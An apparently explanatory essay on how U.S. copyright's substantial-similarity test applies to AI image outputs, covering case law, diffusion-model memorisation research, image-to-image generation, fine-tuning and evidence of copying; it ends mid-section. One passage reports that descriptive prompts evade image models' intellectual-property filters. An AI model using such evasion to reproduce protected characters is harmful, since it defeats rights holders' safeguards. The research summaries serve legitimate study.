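# AI copies of an artist's work and the copyright test of substantial similarity

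## What copyright protects in a picture and what an infringement claim must prove

Generative models are computer programs that make new pictures, text or music after training on very large numbers of existing works. A user types a description, or uploads a picture to start from, and the model produces an image, called its output. Some outputs nearly reproduce a picture an artist made years earlier. Others restage it with changed details, or show something the artist never drew in a style people recognise as hers. Artists object to all of these, but copyright law treats them very differently. In the United States, the difference depends mostly on a test called substantial similarity, which is met when the later picture takes enough of what the law protects in the earlier one. Courts developed that test for human copyists, so the law is easiest to learn from ordinary photographs and paintings.

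### Originality

American copyright protects "original works of authorship" as soon as someone fixes them in a tangible form, and it normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. The U.S. Supreme Court explained what "original" means in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a small Kansas telephone company, refused to license its listings to Feist, which published regional telephone directories, and Feist used them anyway. Feist's 1983 directory had 1,309 entries identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copyists. Feist had plainly copied the listings, but it won because names, towns and numbers in alphabetical order were not original to Rural.

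The Court held that a work is original if its author created it independently, rather than copying it, and it shows at least a minimal degree of creativity. The creativity requirement is very easy to meet. The work does not have to be novel. If two poets or two painters who know nothing of each other create the same work, each has a copyright in it.

Labour earns nothing by itself. Some lower courts had rewarded the effort of compiling facts, a doctrine that went by the name "sweat of the brow", and the Court rejected it. An illustrator who spends ten years arriving at a way of drawing hands has no copyright claim on the strength of the ten years. Nor does a copyright in a painting reach everything in the painting. It covers the components that are original to the author, and anyone may take the rest. (The author also has to be human. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial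 Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that purely AI-generated material gets no copyright, which matters once the maker of an AI copy claims rights in it.)

### Idea and expression

Copyright protects expression, the particular way an author carries out an idea. It does not protect the idea itself, even if the idea is highly original. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery".

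Buccafusco (2025), in *Copyrighting Style*, traces the distinction to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court case about a book on bookkeeping. The copyright barred others from copying the book but not from using its accounting method. In one example, the Court said that a treatise on perspective gives its writer no exclusive right to the modes of drawing it describes, even if nobody had used them before. The Court had no doubt, however, that copyright covered pictures "addressed to the taste", meaning those made for the pleasure of looking at them.

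The line between an idea and its expression is hard to draw. In 1930 Judge Learned Hand pointed out that anyone can describe a play in more and more general terms until only its idea remains, and he admitted that nobody had ever fixed the point at which protection stops, or ever would. The same problem arises with pictures. "A woman at a window" is an idea, while one painter's version of her, with a particular face, coat and light, is expression. "A woman in a yellow coat at a window at dusk, seen from the street" could be either, and many AI prompts are about that detailed.

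### One photograph and one painting

In 1984 Jacobus Rentmeester photographed the basketball player Michael Jordan, then a student, for *Life* magazine. He planted a hoop on a tall pole on a grassy knoll and had Jordan leap with his legs split, in a ballet pose called the grand jeté. He shot from below with strobe lights and a fast shutter, so that Jordan stood out sharply against a cloudless sky. Nike paid $150 to borrow two colour transparencies of the picture, then hired its own photographer. The Nike photo also shows Jordan from below, outdoors, leaping towards a lone hoop with the ball in his left hand, but in front of the Chicago skyline. Rentmeester sued in 2015 over that photo and the "Jumpman" logo that Nike made from it.

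In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a photographer who claimed infringement. The court considered a photographer's choices of subject, pose, lighting, camera angle and depth of field. Copyright protects none of these choices individually. For example, a photographer who invents a lighting technique cannot stop others from using it in their own pictures. Copyright does protect the photographer's selection and arrangement of those elements in the finished image.

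The pose was the difficult issue because Rentmeester had invented it. The court held that his copyright protected the pose only as it appears in his photograph. If someone had photographed Jordan in exactly the same pose from directly overhead, the result would have looked so different that it could not infringe. But if Nike's photographer had reproduced the details of the pose, a jury might have found for Rentmeester even if the background and lighting were different.

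In Rentmeester's photo, Jordan's limbs are bent and he seems to travel forwards. He is a small figure left of centre, partly in shadow, with the sun in the corner of the frame and a hoop that looks out of anyone's reach. In Nike's photo, his limbs are straight and he seems to travel up. He is large, centred and brightly lit, and the hoop is within reach. Both photos show Jordan dunking in a ballet leap, outdoors, against the sky, but the majority classed these shared elements as ideas, even in combination. Judge Owens agreed with most of the analysis and with the result on the logo. However, he would not have ended the claim over the Nike photo at the start of the case, because he thought a jury might reasonably see the two photos as substantially similar.

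In 1972 the wildlife artist Albert Earl Gilbert painted a watercolour, *Cardinals on Apple Blossom*, which he sold for $1,500 with a cheque that mentioned reproduction rights. A few years later he painted *The Cardinal* for the Franklin Mint Corporation, using some of the same sketches, slides and photographs. The company that held the first picture accused him of infringing it. An artist can infringe his own earlier work if someone else owns the copyright.

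In *Franklin Mint Corporation v. National Wildlife Art Exchange, Inc* (1978), the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, compared two paintings by the same artist, Gilbert. Both show a male and a female cardinal in profile, one above the other, on apple branches in blossom. The judges treated these similarities as subject matter, which anyone may use. They also allowed for the conventions of bird painting, which call for minute detail in the plumage and an anatomically correct stance. The pictures differed in other ways. The male and female had changed places, and one male was calm while the other was agitated, with his beak open. *Cardinals on Apple Blossom* had a large yellow butterfly and the later picture had none. The colour, foliage and general composition also varied. The trial judge had believed Gilbert's testimony that he did not copy, after watching him paint another cardinal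 in the courtroom without looking at either picture. The appeals court accepted that finding and added that it would have ruled the same way on the pictures alone.

Copyright also protects the way an artist renders a subject, though this matters more for some artists than for others. The Third Circuit contrasted Monet's paintings of Rouen Cathedral with work of photographic clarity. A viewer can distinguish the cathedral from Monet's rendering of it. In a very exact picture, the subject and the expression converge, so a second artist who paints the same subject in the same technique may produce a similar picture without taking anything the first artist owned.

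Someone who asks an image model for two cardinals on an apple branch is therefore asking for an idea. If the output has Gilbert's birds in the same poses, on the same twigs, with the yellow butterfly in the same place, it contains much of his expression, whatever the prompt was.

### Style

U.S. copyright law generally does not protect style as a separate element of a work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, a report from July 2024, restates this rule in answer to artists who had asked for protection against imitation by AI. One of them told the Office that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation. The Office took the harm seriously and said that remedies should exist for it. But it said that protecting style through copyright would conflict with section 102(b), and that an artist's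 style is in most cases hard to define apart from particular works. The Office added that a request for a picture "in the style of" someone can still lead to infringement if the output replicates protectible elements of a particular work.

The case law is less settled than the rule suggests. Buccafusco finds the federal opinions about evenly split, with *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) the most prominent on the artist's side. Saul Steinberg had drawn a famous view of New York for *The New Yorker*, with the rest of the world shrunk to a strip behind the city, and a film company commissioned a poster modelled on it. The judge found infringement and, in a line lawyers often quote, called style "one ingredient of 'expression'". But the poster repeated much more than Steinberg's style. It had the same bird's-eye view over about four detailed city blocks and a river, and the same band of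 blue wash for the sky above a red horizon. Because Steinberg could compare the poster with a specific drawing, the case is much less help to an artist who complains that a model has learned her style but cannot name a picture that the output resembles.

Buccafusco also criticises such decisions for drifting from protecting one work towards protecting an artist's whole output, and for giving famous artists more protection than unknown ones. He proposes that a defendant should infringe only by taking both the expressive features and the subject they were applied to. In his example, a man named Leo asks an AI model for a picture of his Oregon home town in the style of Frida, a painter who never painted it. Under his proposal, Frida would lose an infringement claim, as she would if Leo had learned her technique and painted the town by hand. He thinks the outcome under present law would probably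 depend on where the court drew the line between idea and expression.

### The owner's rights and the order of a claim

Section 106 of the U.S. Copyright Act, *Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, gives only the copyright owner the right to reproduce a work in copies and to prepare derivative works, meaning works based on the earlier one that recast, transform or adapt it. These two rights matter most for AI pictures. A nearly identical output involves the reproduction right, while an output that turns a photograph into a watercolour may involve the right to prepare derivative works. Selling prints or posting the image online also involves the owner's rights to distribute and display the work.

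An American infringement claim then runs in this order:

1. **A valid copyright.** The plaintiff must own one in an original work. Rentmeester had owned his since 1984, and he registered it in 2014 so that he could sue.
2. **Copying in fact.** The defendant must have made the later work from the earlier one. Direct proof is rare, so plaintiffs usually show access, which means a reasonable opportunity to see the work, together with similarities that one would not expect by chance. The defendant can answer with independent creation, a complete defence however alike the two works are.
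3. **Substantial similarity in protected expression.** The defendant must have taken enough of what copyright covers. Courts have several tests for making the comparison.
4. **Defences.** The main one is fair use, which permits some copying that would otherwise infringe.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, partly because courts have used the phrase "substantial similarity" for both. Similarities that prove copying can be small, and they can involve material that copyright doesn't protect. Rural's four fictitious listings were strong evidence that Feist had copied, but they didn't show that Feist had taken anything original. Rentmeester's claim against Nike failed at step 3 even though Nike had borrowed his transparencies shortly before making its own photo.

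### Intent, credit and plagiarism

Infringement does not require intent. The Third Circuit noted in the cardinals case that copying from memory is as objectionable as tracing. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, writes that the law generally treats infringement as a strict liability wrong, which requires no fault, so a person who uses an image model may be liable for a near copy of a picture she has never seen. Cohen, a computer scientist, finds this hard to defend because users have no feasible general way to tell with confidence whether an output infringes. Some legal scholars would first require an element of volition or causation on the user's part. Not having seen the earlier picture does not by itself establish the defence of independent creation. That defence requires the new picture to have been made without drawing on the earlier one, and the model may have drawn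 on it even if the user did not.

A copyist who credits the artist still needs permission, because section 106 gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to do the things it lists "and to authorize" them. A caption reading "after Rentmeester" does not supply that permission, and it would be evidence that the copyist knew the photograph. The U.S. Code's *Subject Matter and Scope of Copyright* deals with credit separately, in section 106A, which covers the attribution right of "certain authors."

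Plagiarism is passing off someone else's work or ideas as one's own, and it is mostly a matter for universities, publishers and professional reputation. Crediting the original artist avoids plagiarism but not copyright infringement. A painter who copies a seventeenth-century still life and signs it as her own invention commits plagiarism but doesn't infringe, because any copyright in the original expired long ago. If a fan posts an unlicensed copy of a living illustrator's drawing and credits the illustrator, that isn't plagiarism, but it may well be infringement. Selling an AI picture as the artist's own work is a different kind of deception, which Buccafusco assigns mainly to trademark law. The U.S. Copyright Office points to the federal rules against passing off and unfair competition.

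### Outputs and training

Whether a developer may train a model on protected works without permission is a separate question from whether a given output infringes. The U.S. Copyright Office covers training in a separate part of its report. A training claim concerns what the developer did with perhaps millions of works before any user typed a prompt, and a court can decide it without looking at any output. An output claim compares one picture with another. A court could find the training lawful and still hold that a particular image infringes a particular painting. If it found the training unlawful, the artist would still have to show that any output she challenges contains her protected expression.

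## How generative models come to produce near copies

An image model can produce a near copy of an artist's picture in four ways. A text prompt can make the model reproduce a picture it memorised in training. A user can upload the picture and have the model rework it. Somebody can train an existing model further on the artist's work. Or a user can give a newer model the picture as a reference and tell it what to keep and what to change. A picture that a user supplies need not have been in the model's original training data.

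### Diffusion

Most research on copying by image models concerns diffusion models, such as the openly released Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. To train one, developers take a captioned picture, add random noise to it, and have a neural network estimate the noise. They repeat this with millions of pictures and many noise levels. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, often in 50 steps. At each step the network also uses a numerical encoding of the prompt, so that the finished picture fits the words.

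The noising follows one formula:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Here x_0 is the clean picture, ε is random noise, and t measures how far the noising has gone. As t increases, ᾱ_t falls from 1 to almost 0, so the picture's weight in the mixture shrinks and the noise's grows. Stable Diffusion applies the formula to a compressed encoding of the picture rather than to its pixels.

A network that did this training task perfectly would reproduce its training pictures and nothing else. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) explains why this usually doesn't happen. A model first learns to make good new pictures, and starts reproducing its training pictures only if training continues for longer. If the training set is large enough for the size of the network, the network cannot memorise every picture, however long it trains. But this describes the training set as a whole, and the model trains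 on some pictures much more than others.

### Memorisation from a text prompt

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular items from its training data nearly unchanged. *SolidMark* (2025) separates two types. In pixel-level memorisation, the whole output is almost identical to one training picture. In reconstructive memorisation, the output repeats a specific object or person from a training picture, but the rest may differ. Neither type has a precise mathematical definition, so the rates below depend heavily on what each team counted as memorised.

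In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion with 9,000 random captions from a 12-million-picture portion of its training data, then searched that portion for the closest match to each output. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 on an automatic copy-detection measure, and many of those plainly copied an object or a background. The copied material never came from the picture whose caption the researchers had used. Adding the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time. When the team asked for paintings by title and artist, the model often reproduced the known work, with varying accuracy.

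The 1.88% figure could understate or overstate the rate of copying in everyday use. The team searched less than 0.6% of the training data, so it will have missed copies. But captions from the training data are more likely to produce memorised pictures than prompts people write themselves.

A month later, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) reported a stricter test. The researchers picked the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 outputs from each picture's caption, 175 million in all. Each output started from different random noise, so a model generating new pictures should have produced 500 different ones. The researchers looked for captions where at least ten outputs were nearly identical, and compared those outputs with the training data. They confirmed 94 copies using a numerical measure of distance between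 images, and 109 in total after also checking by eye. That is roughly one copy for every 3,200 captions, among the pictures most likely to be copied.

Most of the copies (58%) were photographs of a recognisable person, and products, logos and posters made up most of the rest. About a tenth were other art or graphics. Just over a third of the originals carried an explicit notice restricting their use. The researchers deliberately defined a copy narrowly. They did not count a recognisable new portrait of Barack Obama because it matched no single photograph, and the same rule would have excluded many restaged pictures that an artist might sue about.

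Later work suggests that exact copies have become rarer while looser ones persist. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, described "template" copies, which keep most of a training picture and vary part of it. He found them even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data, and he extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tests Stable Diffusion 2.0 for template copies only, because verbatim ones are much rarer there. In *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), an audit of memorised pictures and the prompts that trigger them, only 39 outputs (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and they came from five pictures. The other memorisation was mostly of layout, which can still matter to a photographer's claim because the Ninth Circuit said Rentmeester's copyright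 protected selection and arrangement.

*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2026 audit, compares 2,500 outputs from each of two models with 2,500 human works and reports no credible case of replication. The audit could not detect copies of pictures outside those 2,500 works, so it provides little evidence of how often a model copies from a training set of millions.

Autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece much as a language model builds a sentence, also memorise training data. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports up to 698 training pictures recovered in 5,000 attempts. The researchers gave the model part of each picture to continue, so the figure shows what the model had stored, not what an ordinary prompt would produce. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) treats the content of a clip and its motion as separate things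 a video model can memorise. It reports extracting training data from several such models with 500 prompts chosen as likely to trigger memorisation.

Much recent research still uses old models. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) relies on 446 pairs of pictures and prompts from Webster's list for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) tests versions 1.4 and 2.0. Outsiders can rarely search the training data of the leading commercial models, and nobody has a comparable figure for how often those models produce near copies.

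### Duplication, model size and filtering

Duplication in the training data has the clearest effect. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) trained a small model on 50,000 tiny pictures, but repeated 64 of them between 2 and 800 times. The repeats made up about a fifth of the enlarged training set. Of 50,000 outputs, 16,605 were copies of a duplicated picture. According to *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), a model tends to memorise the duplicated pictures while still making new ones from the rest. So even if a developer shows thousands of original outputs, the model may still have copied a particular artist's work.

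Besides repetition, the size of the training set affects how often a model copies. Somepalli and colleagues trained one model on 300 photographs of faces and another on 3,000, and compared them with another group's existing model, trained on the full set of 30,000. The 300-image model copied constantly, the 3,000-image model copied occasionally, and the 30,000-image model made faces that were similar but not identical to real ones. Captions also matter. *TACO* (2026) notes that a specific caption strengthens the link between a picture and the words that retrieve it. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes follow-up work in which text conditioning mattered about as much as duplication, and models without text prompts copied far less.

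Larger models seem to memorise more, though the evidence from big systems doesn't separate size from other causes. Nasr and colleagues recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures from Imagen, which had two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) against Stable Diffusion's 890 million. But Imagen also trained for longer on a smaller dataset, and its 1,000 pictures were a more concentrated sample than the 350,000 used to test Stable Diffusion. Imagen also reproduced three of 500 unusual pictures that occurred only once in its training data, while the same approach recovered none from Stable Diffusion after 10,000 attempts. So a famous painting is much more likely to be copied than a drawing its maker posted once, though the drawing is still at some risk.

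Developers can filter at several points, including before training, when they can remove duplicates. This only partly reduces copying. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near duplicates from a set of 50,000 small pictures, the number of copied pictures fell from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger benefit for models like Stable Diffusion, where copying is more closely linked to duplication.

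A model trained only on licensed pictures can still reproduce well-known characters. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable images of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader generated by CommonCanvas, a model trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licences. The paper also prints examples of these characters from the training photographs. A photographer can license her photograph of a costume, but the licence doesn't cover a character that belongs to someone else.

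Companies also filter prompts and outputs. In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues, mainly Sony AI researchers, tested 14 models with 1,809 prompts for characters, celebrities and logos (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). The three open models refused no prompts, and the commercial models refused between about 1% and about 50%. For most of the models, 30–45% of prompts produced an image that an automatic detector classed as recognisable. Prompts that described the subject without naming it still succeeded 27–28% of the time on average. These figures are rough because the detector was right only 67.7% of the time on labelled pictures and tended to report protected subjects that were not there. A recognisable celebrity or logo also raises different legal questions from a copied drawing.

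A filter that looks for names will miss many requests that describe a character without naming it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, got images resembling Iron Man from prompts about a man in red and yellow iron armour.

### Image-to-image generation

Image-to-image generation starts from an uploaded picture instead of pure noise. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) devised the method in *SDEdit* to let people turn rough coloured strokes into realistic images, but it also works on a finished painting. The program adds some noise to the upload, and the model then removes it, guided by a prompt. Adding more noise makes the result look more realistic and less like the upload.

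The user controls the amount of noise with a setting called strength, between 0 and 1. Hugging Face's *Image-to-image*, the manual for a widely used software library, gives a default of 0.8 and explains that the upload has essentially no effect at 1. Strength also determines how many steps run. According to MindSpore Lab, which documents a similar library, 50 steps at strength 0.8 means 40 steps of noise and 40 of denoising. At 0.3, only about the last 15 of the 50 run.

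The formula above shows how much of the upload goes into the starting mixture. These weights follow from the Stable Diffusion noise settings listed in *How to create image to image using stable diffusion manually*, a programmers' forum thread:

| Strength | Steps run, of 50 | Weight of the upload, √ᾱ_t | Weight of the noise, √(1−ᾱ_t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
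| 0.8 | 40 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

At strength 0.3, the uploaded image still outweighs the noise, and the model skips the early steps, when a diffusion model settles the layout. Fine detail comes later. McCormick (2022), who published pictures of the intermediate stages, observed that the model makes its most dramatic changes in the early steps. Without them, figures and large shapes stay where the artist put them, while texture, brushwork and small features shift. At 0.5, McCormick could begin to make out the original under the noise. At 0.8, perhaps the broad areas of light and colour come through, and the prompt determines most of the rest.

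The strength setting is a poor measure of how much of the original's expression survives. A bold poster with three flat shapes withstands more noise than a detailed etching, and a prompt that describes the original closely will bring the output closer to it.

The prompt can also determine how far the result departs from the upload. In *Measuring Similarity between Artistic and AI Generated Images using Siamese Neural Networks*, Castro Elvira, Pineda Rugerio and colleagues (2026) put 81,444 paintings through image-to-image generation with two types of prompt. Moderate prompts changed features such as colour, lighting or technique but kept the composition and main subject. Radical prompts were meant to keep only the concept, as when a cockatoo became a cybernetic being on a holographic vase.

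### Fine-tuning on one artist

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of works. *StyleProtect* (2025) covers three common ways to fine-tune a model on one artist's work. DreamBooth retrains the model so that a chosen word stands for the new subject or style. Learning a text embedding leaves the model unchanged and stores only a numerical representation of the new word. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small set of trainable numbers to selected layers and freezes everything else.

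The LoRA numbers fit in a small file that other people can download and load into the same base model. For *The RenAIssance* (2026), researchers trained a LoRA for 5,000 iterations on historical artworks, then tested it on religious scenes and modern subjects. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026) includes LoRAs for Monet, Levitan and Kyōsai, built on FLUX.1-dev. In the paper's assessment, the outputs carried each artist's palette, composition and brushwork, though none of the images was a work by the artist.

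Fine-tuning can also produce copies because the model trains on a few pictures many times, as Somepalli's 300-face model did. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 2,500 captioned pictures and used them as its memorised examples. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a finding that memorisation in LoRA add-ons grows stronger with rank, which sets how many numbers the add-on file holds.

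The length of training may matter most. In a November 2026 experiment, *From Gist to Verbatim*, Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) froze Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained only eight short lists of numbers, 8,192 numbers in all, on a single picture. This resembles a learned text embedding more than a LoRA. In the examples they show, the outputs first took on the picture's style with other subjects, then showed the same subject with a different pose, clothing and lighting. By step 2,500 the model returned the training picture whatever noise it started from. By the median across 30 pictures, the outputs matched the content about 21 times sooner than the exact appearance. The model itself had generated most of the test pictures, which makes them easy for it to reproduce. Ordinary photographs followed the same pattern, but with very unusual pictures the intermediate stage could shrink or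 vanish.

The same training run can produce a style imitation, a restaged subject or a near copy, depending on when someone stops it. The final file need not contain anything like a stored image, because the base model supplies whatever the file's 8,192 numbers leave out.

People also combine these methods. For example, Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* shows image-to-image generation from a sketch of mountains using Ghibli-Diffusion, a model named after the Japanese animation studio.

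### Editing and following a reference picture

Newer systems, such as Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1, accept a picture and a written instruction together, and the user doesn't have to set a strength value.

Some editing models receive the uploaded image, without added noise, as extra information at every step. They can keep an outline almost exactly while changing the colour and texture throughout, which image-to-image generation at high strength cannot do. NRTK's *Apply Generative Perturbations*, the manual for an image-testing toolkit, describes one such model, InstructPix2Pix. The user types a request such as "make it look like a winter scene" and uses a separate setting to control how much of the original's structure to keep.

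Other tools encode a reference picture as numbers and feed them to the model along with the prompt. Hugging Face's image-to-image software accepts such a reference as an optional input, separate from the picture it starts from. The reference tends to carry over the subject and palette more than exact positions, so the output is likely to show the same subject in a different arrangement. A user can also supply both inputs at once.

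Providers block some of these requests. *MangaFlow* (2026) describes a system that turns stories into manga. Nano Banana's copyright restrictions blocked part of the paper's test set, so it reports results for the 62 stories that went through.

### What each route leaves behind

A suspected memorised output can be investigated using its prompt, the model version and the seed, which is the number that fixes the starting noise. On an open model, anyone who has all three and the other settings can usually make the same picture again. Trying the prompt with other seeds helps show whether the picture was memorised, since a memorised picture keeps coming back. Investigators then have to find the original in the training set, which requires access to the data. Researchers could search Stable Diffusion's training data because it was public. Nasr and colleagues could not publish the matches they found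 in Imagen because its training data was private.

Image-to-image generation leaves an uploaded image file, perhaps with the strength and seed settings. The file may be stored on a company's server or only on the user's computer, where she can delete it. A low-strength output is also evidence, because its outlines may line up with the original's when the two are overlaid.

When a model has been fine-tuned, the evidence is the folder of training pictures and the model file made from them. The person who trained the model may not be the person who typed the prompt. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that people who share such models online name the base model and sometimes publish the training captions. The paper describes a way to try to recover the training pictures by using the shared model and the base model together, so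 the file can provide evidence of what was in the folder even after the folder is gone.

Reference-guided editing can leave two records, the uploaded picture and the user's written instruction. If the service or the user has saved the instruction, it may show explicitly which parts of the artist's picture the user wanted to keep.

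## Proving that the AI picture was copied from the work

An artist who sues over an AI picture has to prove copying in fact. Uploaded files and saved prompts can make this easier than it was with a human painter. The difficult cases are those in which someone who has never heard of the artist writes a text prompt. Courts developed their rules for people, who either had or had not seen the work, but in these cases the user has not seen it and the model has been trained on it.

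### Direct evidence, access and similarity

Direct evidence of copying is an admission, a witness, or a record of the act, such as a saved upload. An artist usually can't get this evidence before she sues, so most plaintiffs begin by pointing to access to the work and similarities that suggest copying.

To prove access, a plaintiff must show more than a bare possibility that the defendant saw the work. Some plaintiffs can trace how the work reached the defendant, as Rentmeester could with his transparencies. Others show that the work had spread so widely that the defendant probably came across it, which is hard for a little-known artist. In *Art Attacks Ink v. MGA Entertainment* (2009), a small company that sold airbrushed T-shirts at fairs accused the maker of the Bratz dolls of copying its big-eyed cartoon girls. The company sold about 2,000 of the shirts a year, and its website loaded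 slowly. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not enough to prove access. But a program that gathers training pictures from the web can collect them from a page that hardly anyone visits. An obscure artist may therefore find it easier to prove that a model had access to her work than that a person did.

Similarities help prove copying when an independent artist would have been unlikely to arrive at them. Two paintings of a lighthouse in a storm will both have a tower and waves. If both also have the same broken pane and the same shadow falling the wrong way, those details suggest that the second painter copied the first. Such details count as evidence even if copyright doesn't protect them, as Rural's fictitious listings did. But close similarities can also come from a common source, such as a stock photograph that both artists worked from, without either having copied the other.

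Under the doctrine of striking similarity, a court will infer access from the likeness alone if two works are similar enough. *Ty v. GMA Accessories* (1997) concerned two beanbag pigs. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, observed that the defendant's pig looked like Ty's, and not like a real pig or any fictional pig in the public domain that the defendant could point to. A defendant can still rebut the inference by disproving access or by showing independent creation.

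Memorised outputs fit this doctrine well, because coincidence is not a serious explanation for a training picture that keeps coming back.

### Independent creation and subconscious copying

The plaintiff has the burden of proving copying, but a defendant who claims independent creation can support that claim with dated sketches, rejected versions and testimony from people who watched the work take shape. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), the Bee Gees had witnesses to the writing of "How Deep Is Your Love" and a tape of them writing it. Ronald Selle had played his own, similar song a few times around Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies. A jury found that the Bee Gees had copied it, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and the Seventh Circuit agreed, because Selle could only speculate about how his song could have reached the band.

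An AI user could offer her prompts and discarded versions in the same way. But they would show only what she contributed, and the dispute is usually about where the model's contribution came from.

A work can infringe copyright even if its maker honestly believes it is independent. In *Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1976), the owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, sued George Harrison over "My Sweet Lord". Both songs repeat one short musical phrase and then a second one, in the same order, and a version of Harrison's song had the same grace note in the same place. The judge found infringement, though he did not think Harrison had copied on purpose. He concluded that Harrison had tried out phrases until one pleased him, and that it pleased him because he subconsciously knew it from a song he did not consciously remember.

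The doctrine of subconscious copying is hard on defendants, because they can't prove that they didn't subconsciously remember a work. In practice, the need to show access limits the doctrine. Harrison had heard a hit record, but a plaintiff with an unpublished song would have failed. The doctrine may also apply to some AI users. Suppose an illustrator generates forty pictures and picks the one that "looks right" because she half remembers the original from a magazine. She didn't draw the picture, but she chose it in much the way Harrison chose his phrases.

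### The end of the inverse ratio rule

For decades the Ninth Circuit followed the inverse ratio rule, under which a plaintiff with stronger proof that the defendant had access to the work needed to show less similarity. The court abandoned the rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), which concerned a claim that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" was copied from "Taurus", an instrumental by the band Spirit. The jury had found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the two songs were not substantially similar. A panel of eleven judges upheld the verdict.

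The judges objected that the rule made no sense at the extremes, because complete access does not make dissimilar works similar. The rule also favoured owners of famous works, for whom access is easy to prove. The judges added that access was losing its value as evidence because so much is now available on demand through services such as YouTube and Netflix. Access is still evidence of copying in fact, but it no longer lowers the amount of protected expression the defendant must have taken.

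If training an image model on a picture counts as access to it, then under the rule that *Skidmore* ended, the owner of every picture in a billion-picture training set could have demanded a lower standard of similarity. Since *Skidmore*, proof that a picture was in the training set helps an artist show copying but doesn't affect the later comparison for substantial similarity.

### When the user never saw the original

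Suppose a woman types "lighthouse in a storm, woodcut" into an AI image generator and receives a near copy of a print that was in its training data. If she had never heard of the artist, can she claim independent creation?

One answer is that the user can't claim independent creation, because the model's access to the print counts. Copying in fact depends on how the picture was made, and the process that made this one used the print. Similarly, a publisher that prints a plagiarised novel can't claim independent creation merely because its editors never read the original, if the writer had read it. *Bright Tunes* also supports this answer, since Harrison lost even though he didn't know he was copying. In practice, if only the user's access counted, anyone could get a lawful copy of a protected picture by having a model make it for someone who had never seen the original.

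The opposite answer is that training should not count as access, because the user being sued did not look at the print or choose to reproduce it. The law has long allowed for honest coincidence, as in the Supreme Court's example of two poets who write the same poem. Treating training as access would also be too broad, since every artist whose work is on the web could then show access against every user of every large model. The *Skidmore* judges had already complained that access was becoming too easy to show. And one picture among a billion may have had no effect on the output.

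The first answer seems better when the likeness is striking. The user's case for independent creation is that the expression originated with her, and it didn't. The model supplied it. Her innocence is a good reason to ask whether she should be the one who pays, but that is a question about liability, and it does not change where the picture came from. The second answer is right that presence in a training set proves little by itself. An artist who can show only that her print was among a billion files, and that the output is also a woodcut of a lighthouse, has not shown copying. (Japanese law meets the same problem under the name of reliance.)

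The training data can also help the user. If the artist first published her print in June and the developer had finished training the model in March, the model cannot have learned the print from its training data. Unless someone uploaded the print to the model, the likeness is a coincidence or the two pictures share a source. But the developer holds the facts about training, and for most commercial models neither the artist nor the user can check them without a court order.

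### Attribution decay

Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tested how much a single training picture affects an output. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the work, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. The obvious experiment is to generate a picture, retrain the model from scratch without one of its training pictures, and generate again. Doing this for every picture in a large training set would take far too much computing, so earlier researchers estimated the effect instead of measuring it.

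Dai and Gifford built a model for which the measurement takes little computation. Their "diffusion ensemble" consists of many smaller components, each trained on a different subset of the data. To find out what the ensemble would produce without a given picture, they switch off every component that trained on it. By standard measures, the ensemble's pictures were about as good as those from 24 conventional diffusion models trained on the same data.

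Removing each training item in turn produces a collection of alternative outputs. The researchers take the alternative that differs most from the original output and measure how far apart the two are. They call this distance the counterfactual radius. In symbols:

R = max_i d(x, x_−i)

Here x is the original output, x_−i is the output after removing item i, and d measures how much two pictures differ. If R is close to zero, no single item had much effect on the output.

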